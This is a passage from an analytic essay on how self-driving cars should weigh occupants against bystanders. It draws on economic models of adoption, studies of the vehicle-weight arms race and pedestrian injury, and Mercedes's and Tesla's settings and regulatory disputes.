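All the potential victims in the table are car owners, which is what makes it a shared dilemma. The result changes when some of the three people in danger own no car:

| Car owners among the three people in danger | Owner's risk if all cars minimise harm | Owner's risk if all cars protect occupants | Non-owners killed per emergency if all cars protect occupants |
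|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In every row, protective settings kill three people where harm-minimising settings would kill one. But owners as a group are worse off only in the first two rows. In the third they gain nothing from a mandatory setting, and in the last they do better without one. They could all agree on protective cars and be content, because all the harm would fall on people outside the agreement.

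The extra deaths among people who own no car are an externality of the owners' choices. These people can't protect themselves by choosing a different setting, and they have no contribution to withhold if owners behave badly. Gogoll and Müller's appeal to everyone's own interest therefore works only for people who both drive and share the risk to pedestrians. Most motorists share it to some extent, since they also cross streets and their children walk to school. How much of a dilemma remains depends on how that risk is divided between people who drive and people who never do.

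The philosopher Kauppinen, whom Klampfer discusses, argues that this asymmetry should count against the owners. They chose to use a machine they knew might fail, so they have a weaker claim to protection than people who happened to be nearby. Klampfer doubts that buying a car is enough to lose part of that claim, but accepts the milder conclusion that always giving passengers priority would be unjust.

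### When a strict rule keeps people in older cars

So far we have assumed that everyone already has an automated car. In reality people can keep driving themselves, and a rule they dislike may encourage them to do so. In their survey paper, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, Bonnefon and colleagues raised the possibility that requiring harm-minimising cars could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology.

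Feess and Muehlheusser (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this into a formal model. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Automated cars have fewer accidents than ordinary ones, but some accidents remain unavoidable, and in those the car must put the harm on its passengers or on others.
- Drivers care about other people to some degree, but are more willing to adopt a car that favours its passengers.
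- Adopting an automated car has a cost in itself for people who would rather drive.
- A regulator sets the level of passenger protection, and people decide whether to adopt the cars on those terms.

The regulator would ideally have everyone in a harm-minimising car. Since people can refuse, it has to seek the best result their choices allow, which economists call the second best. In the working paper that preceded the published article, Feess and Muehlheusser (2022) describe a trade-off in which minimising harm is best once a crash is unavoidable, but makes people less willing to get into the safer car beforehand. They conclude that the regulator should set passenger protection rather high.

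The effect can be large, as some invented figures show. Suppose that ordinary cars cause 10 deaths per unit of traffic, harm-minimising cars 2 and protective cars 2.2. If a strict rule holds adoption of harm-minimising cars to 30%, total deaths are 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6. If protective cars reach 60%, the total is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 10, or about 5.3. Protective cars save more lives in this example because they replace more ordinary cars. They would do better than the strict rule at any adoption rate above about 31%. At 60% adoption, they would still do better unless they caused 6 or more deaths per unit of traffic, at least three times as many as harm-minimising cars.

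Bystanders might gain too. Suppose they make up 4 of the 10 deaths ordinary cars cause and 0.8 of the 2 that harm-minimising cars cause. Under the strict rule, about 3.0 bystanders die. With protective cars at 60%, about 2.9 die, even if every death those cars cause is a bystander's. Ordinary cars are the most dangerous to pedestrians in this example, so a protective setting partly offsets its external cost by attracting drivers away from them.

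Feess and Muehlheusser find that making automated cars safer can move the best level of passenger protection in either direction. The same kind of invented figures can produce both results. In each row below, protective cars cause 10% more deaths than harm-minimising ones, and ordinary cars still cause 10:

| Automated cars are ... | Total deaths under a strict rule | Total deaths with protective cars |
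|---|---|---|
| barely safer than ordinary cars (9 or 9.9 deaths, 30% or 60% adoption) | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| much safer (2 or 2.2 deaths, 30% or 60% adoption) | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| so safe that 90% adopt either kind (1 or 1.1 deaths) | 1.9 | 2.0 |

When autonomous cars are barely safer than human drivers, persuading another driver to switch saves very few lives, so a strict rule is better. As the cars improve, each switch saves more lives, which favours a setting that protects passengers. Once the cars are so safe that nearly everyone wants one anyway, that setting attracts no new buyers and only adds deaths.

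The model's other two parameters are drivers' concern for others and their reluctance to adopt. In the invented example, protection is worthwhile when attracting extra drivers saves more lives than are lost by giving a more selfish car to people who would have adopted anyway. Greater concern for others should therefore favour a stricter rule, because fewer people would refuse a harm-minimising car. If adoption under the strict rule rose from 30% to 59%, it would do slightly better than protective cars at 60%. Greater reluctance should favour protective cars, unless it is so strong that no level of protection would overcome it. When few people would adopt anyway, the extra selfishness does harm in few cars, so even a small gain in adoption outweighs that harm.

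The weakest part of the case is the assumed gap in adoption. Bonnefon's American respondents reported such a gap, but the average respondent in the British and Japanese pricing survey would not pay extra for an occupant-protecting car. If those averages carried over to sales, a strict rule would deter few adopters and might attract some. The argument also applies only until ordinary cars disappear. After that, only the comparison between 2 deaths and 2.2 remains, and it favours the harm-minimising rule.

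In an extension of the model, Feess and Muehlheusser find that protecting passengers has another benefit, because pedestrians and cyclists take more care when a car is less likely to spare them. This may reduce crashes, but the extra care burdens bystanders, for example through longer waits at the kerb and bicycle journeys they decide not to make. Small children also can't take much more care, however the cars behave.

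### The case for limiting choice

Klampfer accepts much of this reasoning about adoption but begins by defending state power. A liberal state may restrict people's freedom to stop them from harming others, and a protective car makes its owner safer by raising the risk to people who had no say in the purchase. Governments already regulate cars for such reasons, through emission limits, compulsory insurance and speed limits. Klampfer also answers the complaint that a ban on protective cars would impose a risk on buyers against their will. Compulsory seat belts and vaccination also impose small risks, Klampfer replies, and states justify them by their benefits.

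Two other arguments for a ban are less familiar. First, a ban would take nothing away from anyone if it came before protective cars were on sale, and some theorists think withholding an option is easier to justify than withdrawing it. Second, an owner who survives at somebody else's expense can say that the machine made the decision, so a protective car lets people benefit from conduct they might be ashamed to carry out themselves. Klampfer would like the law to end this "moral parasitism".

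Klampfer concedes that harm to others does not always justify a ban, since most countries allow people to buy large SUVs that endanger others. A ban meant to save lives would also fail if it kept enough people in ordinary cars. Klampfer therefore argues that a state might have to tolerate protective cars because of the lives they save. The state would keep consumer freedom and safety but give up some fairness in who gets hurt. Klampfer thinks this loss would be modest, because far fewer crashes must also mean far fewer unjust deaths.

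That last inference does not always hold. Suppose ordinary cars kill 10 people, 2 of them bystanders, while protective cars kill 2.2, all of them bystanders. Total deaths would fall by more than three-quarters, but bystander deaths would rise from 2 to 2.2. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a regulator would have to count bystanders separately.

Klampfer eventually proposes a compromise setting, in which the car would minimise harm with a slight bias towards its passengers, on the grounds that people may give their own lives some extra weight and are not obliged to be heroic. If the weight w on the occupant's risk were 1.4, the car would still sacrifice a lone occupant to save two people. It would differ from a strictly harm-minimising car only when choosing between one life and another, where the total harm is the same. A slight bias would therefore do almost no extra harm in dilemmas,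 and it might reassure buyers. The real harm would arise in ordinary driving, where the car would pass a little closer to cyclists on many journeys.

Klampfer prefers to promote such cars through subsidies, lower road taxes, insurance discounts and nudges rather than a ban. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, for example by making the harm-minimising setting the default. The evidence for nudges is poor, since the ones Gill tried made no difference.

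Subsidies might work better. Suppose the chance of the one-against-three emergency is 1 in 100,000 over a car's life, and the owner would pay £30 to avoid a risk of death that size. A £31 subsidy would then persuade a selfish but well-informed buyer to choose the harm-minimising car. But the British respondents who chose between options with prices valued the differences between programs at thousands of pounds. If buyers ignore the odds of such a crash, the subsidy needed to persuade the protective minority could be far larger than the risk would justify.

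### What makers would do

Nobody sells anything in these models. Gogoll and Müller's owners pick a setting directly, and in Feess and Muehlheusser's model the regulator picks it. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, a survey of the economics of automated cars, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser note that the model of dilemmas Muehlheusser co-wrote does not include "a full-fledged market setting". Other models in the survey include demand. In one, the maker decides how much to spend on safety, buyers respond, and their choices determine the mix of cars on the road. But the maker chooses only how safe the car is overall, not whose safety comes first.

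Most safety features, such as a stronger frame, add to the cost of every car, but the ethical setting is a weight in software that costs almost nothing to change. If one maker gained sales by raising w, its rivals could copy the change in their next update. All of them would then have more protective cars and none would have gained customers, so the firms would face the same dilemma as the owners. This could happen faster than in Gogoll and Müller's account, because a few companies can change millions of cars without waiting for owners to become disillusioned.

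A very large carmaker would have a reason not to promise every buyer that its cars will put their own passengers first. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) examines the policy of a Mercedes-Benz official who wanted to prevent even one death among passengers in the firm's self-driving cars. The policy becomes unclear when two of the cars that might crash are Mercedes. If the firm applied it across the fleet, it might sacrifice a passenger in one car to save two in another, breaking its promise to protect that passenger.

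The invented case roughly shows when this matters. Suppose a maker has a share m of all cars and wants to keep as many of its own customers alive as possible. A protective response saves one customer and kills three other owners, of whom 3m on average are also its customers. The maker therefore loses more customers than it saves once m exceeds a third. With a tenth of the market it would protect its passengers, and with half it would minimise harm among owners. Competition between many small makers therefore contributes to the bad result, although even a monopolist would have no such reason to spare a pedestrian who never buys a car.

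Reputation could restrain small makers too, but it is hard to predict which choices it would discourage. A firm's reputation would suffer if its car killed three children to save one adult, or if it drove a customer into a wall. *Whose Life Should Your Car Save?*, an article about the survey findings, notes that carmakers had generally kept silent about the choice. Their silence is understandable, since either answer could offend somebody. Reputation also depends on events that people can see. A car that regularly gives cyclists a little less room might cause more injuries than one notorious crash without attracting any attention.

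The customer may be a passenger rather than an owner. Di and colleagues expect automated cars to arrive mainly as fleets of driverless taxis, because the cars are expensive and shared rides would be cheaper than owning one. Passengers would then choose a company for each trip, probably by price and waiting time, and each operator would set w for its whole fleet. People who ride in the morning and walk in the evening would be exposed to the same company's cars as both passengers and pedestrians. An operator with most of a city's trips would therefore have some commercial reason to care about its customers' safety when they walk, but much less reason to care about residents who never use its taxis.

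## What do purchases of ordinary cars reveal?

Surveys and models don't show what people would do with their own money. There are no decades of sales figures for ethical settings, but drivers have long been able to buy protection that puts others at risk. When two vehicles collide, the heavier one pushes the lighter one backwards, so people in the heavier vehicle experience less force and people in the lighter one experience more. The market for vehicle size is therefore the closest existing market to one in ethical settings, and economists have studied it using real purchases and crashes.

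### From sales figures to values

Economists usually begin with a demand model, in which a car is a bundle of attributes such as price, weight, power and safety. They estimate how much each attribute changes sales when the others stay the same. Suppose that adding $1,000 to the price of a car cuts its sales by 5%, while a safety award raises them by 11%. The award then offsets a price rise of about $2,200, which is roughly what buyers are willing to pay for it.

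Suppose also that cars with the award lower an owner's chance of dying by 1 in 5,000 over the life of the car. A group of 5,000 buyers would together pay $11 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is the total that many people pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. American agencies use such values to weigh the costs and benefits of rules. The Department of Transportation's figure was $5.8 million in 2008, and the Environmental Protection Agency now recommends $10.7 million.

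The method makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, because expensive cars are often better in ways that no dataset records and so sell well despite their prices. A more important limit here is that car purchases show only what buyers will pay to reduce their own risk. Economists use the same figure to price harm to strangers, which is reasonable, since strangers value their lives too. But the purchases don't show that buyers would pay that much, or anything, to protect a stranger.

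### What extra weight does to other people

*Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) examined more than ten million police accident reports from eight American states. It found that when the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier, a death in the struck vehicle was 40% to 50% more likely and a serious injury was 17% to 20% more likely. The Honda Civic gained about that much weight between 1981 and 2014.

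Heavy vehicles might simply attract aggressive drivers who have worse crashes. In the working paper that preceded the published study, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) therefore estimated the effect in three ways:

- They compared collisions within the same city, allowing for weather, hour, type of road, the drivers' age and sex, seat belts and the weight of the struck vehicle. An extra 1,000 pounds raised the risk of a death by 47%.
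- They compared versions of the same model before and after a redesign changed its weight, since a model's customers probably stay much the same. The increase was 58%, based on only four states.
- They used the number of people in the striking vehicle, each of whom adds about 164 pounds. The increase was 46%.

Any one of these three methods could mislead. For example, people carrying passengers may drive differently from people alone. But the methods rely on different sources of variation, so they are unlikely to be wrong by similar amounts. Anderson and Auffhammer also looked at collisions between vehicles of equal weight. If heavy vehicles attracted dangerous drivers, crashes between two heavy vehicles should have been especially deadly, but they were not.

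The working paper turns the effect into money with a short formula:

external cost = added risk of a death per collision × chance of a collision × value of a statistical life

An extra 1,000 pounds adds 0.11 percentage points to the risk that a collision kills someone in the other vehicle. With a 3.65% chance of such a collision each year and a value of $5.8 million per life, the cost is 0.0011 × 0.0365 × $5.8 million, or about $233 a year. The extra weight raises the owner's chance of being in a crash that kills someone in another vehicle by about 1 in 25,000 each year.

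For the whole country, Anderson and Auffhammer compared the average vehicle with the lightest practical one, which weighs 1,850 pounds. The extra weight cost people in other vehicles $79 billion a year. Including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and larger pile-ups raised the total to $136 billion, or $586 per vehicle.

Anderson and Auffhammer found that extra weight protects a vehicle's occupants about as much as it endangers the people it hits, so in two-vehicle crashes it mostly shifts harm from one group to the other. They expect that deaths and serious injuries would not rise if every vehicle were 1,000 pounds lighter. Americans would therefore not save $136 billion by switching to tiny cars, and the savings they did get would come mainly from fuel and materials.

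The law could make owners pay for the transfer, but American drivers are generally liable only if they were negligent, and driving a heavy vehicle carefully is not negligent. Even negligent drivers can rarely pay. Only 7% of American families had more than $1 million in 2001, and at the time of the working paper 44 states required $25,000 or less of insurance per injured person. The price of a car therefore reflected almost none of the risk it posed to other people's lives.

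### The contest to buy heavier vehicles

Between 1981 and 2006, light trucks (SUVs, pickups and vans) grew from 17% of new American vehicles to about half. Economists call this an arms race, a form of prisoner's dilemma, because each purchase gives other drivers a reason to buy something larger.

White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that large vehicles cause at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people for each one their own occupants avoid. White also estimated that replacing a million cars with light trucks would kill 34 to 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each year. White's ratio is much worse than the even exchange that Anderson and Auffhammer found, partly because it covers people outside vehicles and compares whole types of vehicle. Light trucks are also taller and stiffer than cars, and Anderson and Auffhammer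 found that being hit by one was more dangerous even when it weighed no more than a car.

A working paper with the same title, White (2002), uses an invented town to show how such a contest might develop. The town has ten crashes a year, each between two vehicles. A crash costs $15 if both are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if one is heavy and the other light. The yearly cost is $150 when every vehicle is light, rises to $190 when 40% are heavy, and falls to $100 when all are heavy. Real towns are less likely to see that final fall, since Anderson and Auffhammer found that crashes between two heavy vehicles were no safer than crashes between two light ones. Real towns also have pedestrians, whom White treats as "ultra-light vehicles" and who stay light however heavy the vehicles become.

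Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, tried to measure how much of the growth in light trucks came from the contest. Li estimated a demand model from sales between 1999 and 2006 and put the added risk to others at $2,444 over a light truck's lifetime. According to *Vehicular Brinksmanship*, Li's summary for the magazine *Resources*, a tax of that amount on buyers in 2006 would have cut sales of new light trucks by 12.3% and prevented harm equivalent to 204 deaths, counting 20 incapacitating injuries as one death.

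About seven in eight of those sales would therefore have gone ahead even if buyers had paid for the danger to others. Most buyers evidently valued something about the vehicles highly, but the estimate doesn't show whether it was safety, space or appearance.

### A rating that counted weight

Buyers also respond to what they are told about safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit set up by American insurers, gives its Top Safety Pick award to vehicles that do well in its tests. The frontal tests drive a vehicle into a fixed barrier, which imitates a collision with another vehicle of the same weight, so the results leave out the advantage of being heavier. Monfort reports in *Vehicle size and weight* that a small Kia and a very small Toyota with good ratings did badly when IIHS crashed them into larger vehicles from the same makers.

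In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) asked what buyers would do if safety ratings counted weight. No such rating exists, so they derived the answer from two measurements made in Texas.

Duong and Scott first measured how much the award affects sales. Comparing winners with losers would not isolate this effect, because winners may be better cars in other ways. But IIHS changes its criteria almost every year, so cars with the same test results could win in one year and lose in another. Headlights didn't matter in 2017, for example, but in 2018 a winner needed at least an "acceptable" headlight rating. Using registrations from 2014 to 2019 and holding test results constant, they found that the award raised a model's sales by about 11%. Some of this increase probably came from dealers and makers advertising the award, but the effect on the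 mix of cars on the road is the same whatever the reason.

They then used police records to compare the award with weight as a source of safety. In two-car collisions, where the average risk of a death in a car was 0.11%, award-winning cars had a risk about 0.018 percentage points lower. (The paper's text gives a reduction ten times as large, which would exceed the entire risk, but its calculations use the smaller figure.) An extra 1,000 pounds changed the risk by 0.034 percentage points, which for the people in the other car was an increase of 31%, somewhat less than Anderson and Auffhammer found with older vehicles.

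Combining the two gives an estimate of how a rating that counted weight would affect sales. An extra 1,000 pounds would be worth 0.034 ÷ 0.018, or about 1.9 awards. At 11% per award, the rating would raise a model's sales by about 20% for every 1,000 pounds it weighed, on top of any existing preference for size. Heavy vehicles that missed the award, such as the Lincoln Navigator in 2016, might have replaced light winners such as that year's Honda Civic.

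The arms race arises because extra weight protects people more when the vehicles around them are heavier, so extra weight would improve a vehicle's rating more as the average weight rose. Adding 1,000 pounds to a vehicle would raise its sales by about 20% if the average vehicle weighed 3,800 pounds, and by about 25% if the average were 4,300 pounds. Duong and Scott calculate that buyers would choose vehicles about 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle.

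That figure is a forecast of how drivers would respond to a different rating, not a measurement of how they behave now. It leaves out any direct response to seeing larger vehicles on the road. The forecast is also imprecise. It depends on an interaction term whose standard error is about two-thirds the size of the estimate, so the data do not rule out an effect of zero.

Duong and Scott estimate that the heavier new vehicles would impose a cost of $213 million a year on people in other vehicles. At $10.7 million per life, that is about 20 deaths a year. The cost ranges from $174 million to $363 million under other assumptions about how quickly people replace their cars. Owners of new vehicles would be safer, but people in older, lighter ones would be less safe. After about 17 years, today's new vehicles would be lighter than average, and their occupants would be at greater risk.

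More accurate information could therefore increase total harm. Each buyer would act sensibly on it, but much of the safety they gained would come from making other people less safe. The fleet would also become heavier, causing more pollution and road wear, which are not included in the $213 million. This is a good reason for a rating agency to leave weight out of its ratings, even though buyers who want to survive a crash would like to know about it.

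Duong and Scott assume that weight protects a car's own occupants as much as it endangers the people the car hits, but IIHS researchers report in *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) that this no longer holds for heavy vehicles. They measured driver deaths per million registered vehicles a year. For cars lighter than the average of 4,000 pounds, an extra 500 pounds was associated with 17 fewer deaths among their own drivers and at most one more among drivers of the cars they hit. For pickups heavier than the average, it was associated with no more than one fewer death among their own drivers and seven more among drivers of the cars they hit. An accurate rating of protection for the buyer might therefore steer people away from small cars without pushing them towards the largest pickups. However, the IIHS figures may partly reflect who drives these vehicles and how far,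 whereas Duong and Scott looked only at what happened once two cars had collided.

### People on foot

A car's exact weight hardly matters to a pedestrian it hits, because any car is so much heavier than a person. The height and shape of its front matter more, because a tall front hits the chest or head and tends to throw the person forward into the road. Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, combined American crash records with vehicle dimensions and found that an extra 10 cm of front-end height was associated with a 22% higher risk of death for a struck pedestrian. Tyndall estimates that limiting front ends to 1.25 metres would prevent 509 pedestrian deaths a year. IIHS's *Pedestrians and bicyclists* reports 7,314 pedestrian deaths in total for 2023.

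Other studies have found similar results. Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024), in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, measured the fronts of vehicles in 17,897 crashes. Tall fronts, whether blunt or sloped, were associated with a risk of death about 45% higher than low, sloping ones. An analysis of 202 crashes, which IIHS describes in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), took speed into account. At 27 miles per hour, a pedestrian had a 30% chance of serious injury from a car of typical height and a 62% chance from a typical pickup. Deaths followed the same pattern, but there were too few to be sure.

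The latest work, *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (Mueller and Jermakian, 2026), examines how pedestrians struck in Michigan between 2015 and 2024 were injured. With the tallest vehicles, head injuries commonly came from the grille, headlights and front edge of the bonnet, while with lower vehicles they came mainly from the bonnet's surface and the windscreen. American pedestrian deaths have risen by 78% since 2009, though larger vehicles are only one possible cause.

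Unlike extra weight, a tall, blunt front doesn't obviously protect the people inside. Buyers may get a better view of the road, or like how it looks. The added danger to pedestrians may therefore be a side effect of styling that no buyer wanted, so the sales aren't evidence that motorists knowingly accepted it.

### Reading a value from a purchase

If people bought heavy vehicles purely for safety and knew all the risks, their purchases would show how much they cared about strangers. In the earlier models, a buyer gave each stranger's life a fraction *a* of the weight they gave their own. The estimates above imply very different values of *a* at which the danger to others would outweigh the buyer's own gain in safety:

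| Purchase | Harm to others for each unit of harm avoided by the occupants | Value of *a* above which safety is a reason not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 extra pounds on a car lighter than average (IIHS) | at most 0.06 | 17 |
| 1,000 extra pounds, two-vehicle crashes (Anderson and Auffhammer) | about 1 | 1 |
| Light truck in place of a car (White, 2002) | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Light truck in place of a car (White, 2004) | at least 4.3 | 0.23 or less |
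| 500 extra pounds on a pickup heavier than average (IIHS) | about 7 or more | 0.14 or less |

Moving from a very small car to a medium one makes sense even for someone who cares about strangers as much as about themselves. Buying a still heavier pickup for safety makes sense only for someone who values a stranger's life at less than about a seventh of their own. But this reasoning applies only if the buyer knows the figures, and few can. Buyers can learn from American safety awards how well a car protects the people inside. According to IIHS, drivers commonly believe that bigger is always safer, which is no longer true. A buyer who believes this and has never thought about the people in the other car reveals nothing about *a*.

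Buyers also choose cars for reasons other than safety. Duong and Scott's demand model suggests that sales rise steeply with weight even when safety awards stay the same, but they do not treat this as a causal effect, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell from purchases alone whether buyers want protection or room. A large family may choose the same SUV as a nervous commuter or someone who wants to impress the neighbours. Past regulation affected sales too. Li notes that light trucks faced looser rules on fuel economy and body design, partly because carmakers lobbied.

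There is better evidence that safety is one motive. Scott (2022), in *Pounds That Save*, studied crashes in which at least one person died. Who dies in such a crash is partly a matter of chance. Households living near someone who died went on to buy significantly larger vehicles than similar households living near someone who survived. The death presumably didn't change the neighbours' need for boot space, so the most likely explanation is that it made them think about their own safety. The result shows that some people buy larger vehicles for protection, but not what share of buyers do so or whether they considered the risk to others.

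Budgets also limit what purchases can reveal. In Duong and Scott's forecast, the losers are people in older, lighter cars, many of whom probably could not afford an alternative. Their purchases do not show that they accepted the extra risk, because it came from other people's later purchases.

### From steel to software

A heavy car combines protection with other features, such as extra seats and the ability to tow a caravan. A software setting would separate some of these, because the weight *w* that a car's planner puts on its occupant's risk affects neither seating nor towing. If two cars differed only in *w* and buyers understood the difference, sales would measure their wish for protection more cleanly than SUV sales do. In practice, carmakers might sell a high *w* together with better sensors or a luxury brand, which would again make it hard to tell why people bought the car.

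The reasons buyers limit weight would also disappear. Anderson and Auffhammer describe a buyer who adds weight until further protection is no longer worth the extra fuel, the higher price and the trouble of parking. A higher *w* has none of these drawbacks. Demand for selfish software could therefore go further than demand for heavy cars, although a car that put its occupants' safety above all else might brake so often, or take such long detours, that people tired of it.

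In two-vehicle crashes, extra weight mostly moves harm from one vehicle to the other. But a protective setting can make a car kill three people to save one, so a contest over settings could increase the number of deaths as well as change who dies. The $136 billion estimate therefore doesn't indicate what such a contest would cost.

The response to the IIHS award is more likely to carry over. The badge raised sales by 11%, even when the underlying test results were the same. Buyers who could never compare two values of *w* might still respond to a badge for passenger protection, so whoever designed it would influence the market. Driving a car into a fixed barrier cannot measure *w*, because the planner has no one else's safety to weigh against the occupant's. A badge based on how often a car's own passengers were hurt in traffic would reward a high *w*, just as a rating that counted weight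 would reward heavy cars. Including injuries to other people would weaken that reward.

Carmakers have also reduced the harm SUVs do to others without waiting for buyers to ask. From 2009, under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped to arrange, they changed the fronts of SUVs and pickups to line up with the crumple zones of cars. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22 the difference had fallen to 20%, largely because of that redesign and stronger cars with side airbags. Makers would have more reason to break a similar agreement to lower *w*, because it would take some protection away from their own customers, while realigning a front end need not make an SUV's passengers less safe.

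Software would at least be quicker to change. New sales replace only about 5.6% of American vehicles a year, so a fleet that has become too heavy stays that way for many years. A maker could lower *w* in every car it has sold with a single update, but it could also raise *w* that way, and last year's sales would then be weak evidence about the cars those buyers now own.

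## What have makers of automated cars offered, and can buyers tell what they are getting?

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager who worked on driver assistance and active safety, seemed to promise that the company's self-driving cars would put their passengers first. He was speaking to *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show. According to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the magazine reported that all the firm's future driverless cars would "prioritize saving the people they carry".

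Von Hugo argued, as Fortune (2016) reported, that crashes are chaotic and a car that sacrifices itself can't know what will happen next to the people it has spared, so "you save the ones you know you can save". This reasoning doesn't require passengers to count for more than other people. Suppose a car can either save its one passenger with a probability of 95%, or give up the passenger for a 40% chance of saving each of two pedestrians. The first choice saves 0.95 lives on average and the second saves 0.8, so even a harm-minimising car would protect the passenger. If the pedestrians' chances rose to 50%, it would give up the passenger. A customer who heard only that Mercedes protects passengers couldn't tell whether the company valued them more than other people or distrusted its predictions about everyone else.

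Mercedes withdrew the promise within about a week. It told Fortune that von Hugo had been misquoted, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. According to Jalopnik's summary, the company now held that giving occupants priority would be unethical, unacceptable and illegal. The new position may have calmed the critics, but customers learned even less from it, because a car's planning software has to give each person's risk some weight to choose a path.

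Pedestrians, journalists and legislators read about the promise too, along with *Car and Driver*'s readers. *Whose Life Should Your Car Save?* argues that a carmaker can either offend the public with a car that puts its passengers first or frighten buyers with an impartial one. The Mercedes episode supports the claim about the public, and the claim about buyers rests on the paper's surveys. If the paper is right, a carmaker that wants to put its passengers first has a good reason to do so without advertising it.

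### The settings on sale

Makers do advertise driving style. Tesla sells a system, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD in the US, that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. Drivers can choose from five profiles, Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth is the slowest. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted by Electrek, Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the columnist and Tesla owner Magid complains that the company has removed an older control that let drivers set a maximum speed. They now have to use one of the profiles instead.

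A driving profile is part of a car's ethical setting even if its name doesn't refer to safety. In the earlier cyclist example, the car made its occupant safer by putting the cyclist in more danger. With a fast profile, both face more danger, and only the occupant saves time.

Sales of the system show little about which profile people want, because a single price, which Magid gives as $8,000 or $99 a month, covers all of them. Figures on how many miles owners drive in each profile would be more useful, and Tesla could collect them. But switching profiles is free, so even those figures would not show what anyone would pay for a faster or gentler car.

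Tesla has twice withdrawn an aggressive option, though not because buyers rejected it. Mad Max first appeared in testing in 2018, and according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, Tesla removed it after a public outcry. The other option, the "rolling stop", let cars testing FSD from late 2020 pass through some junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without halting. According to the recall report that Tesla filed in early 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, the car had to detect no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but a pedestrian whom the sensors missed would have lost the protection of the full stop. Tesla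 knew of no crashes that the feature had caused, and after meetings with NHTSA it disabled the feature in about 54,000 cars through a software update.

Tesla brought back its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode in October 2025. NHTSA asked Tesla for information within days and said that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas because of 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports predate the mode's return, so they are evidence about Tesla's driver assistance system as a whole.

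NHTSA's statement matters for the market as well as the courts, because if the driver is responsible for the speed, Tesla can sell a fast profile while its customer carries much of the legal risk. That risk could reduce demand if drivers expected to be fined or sued, but this works only if they pay attention while driving. A congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

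### Sweden's objection

In Europe, Tesla gave drivers two other controls instead of the five profiles. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the surrounding traffic. The Finnish transport agency Traficom says this can happen when the system is unsure of the speed limit. Speed Offset let drivers set the car to exceed the legal limit by up to 50%.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. Other EU countries could recognise that approval individually (Electrek, 2026), but EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the committee that would vote, warning that letting automated systems routinely break speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's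 Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). The agency recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed the ability to speed.

Officials elsewhere relied on the driver. Denmark's road authority said drivers remain fully responsible for keeping to the limit, and an Estonian official gave a similar reason for approving the system despite concerns about speeding. Holding the driver responsible settles who is to blame after a crash, but it doesn't protect the person in the road. The following figures compare cars on a street with a limit of 50 km/h, where a child has run out just far enough ahead for a car at the limit to stop in time. All the cars start to brake at the same point and brake equally hard.

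| Speed Offset | Car's speed | Time the owner saves per kilometre | Speed at which the car hits the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 km/h | – | 0 |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 6.5 seconds | 23 km/h |
| 50% | 75 km/h | 24 seconds | 56 km/h |

The last column is calculated from the relationship between braking distance and speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at v is still moving at √(v² − 50²) at the point where the slower car has stopped.

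In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum offset from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The offset also returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), reports that Germany had offered its vote in return for the 10% cap and a new name. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and RDW says this name will appear on the car's display and in the manual.

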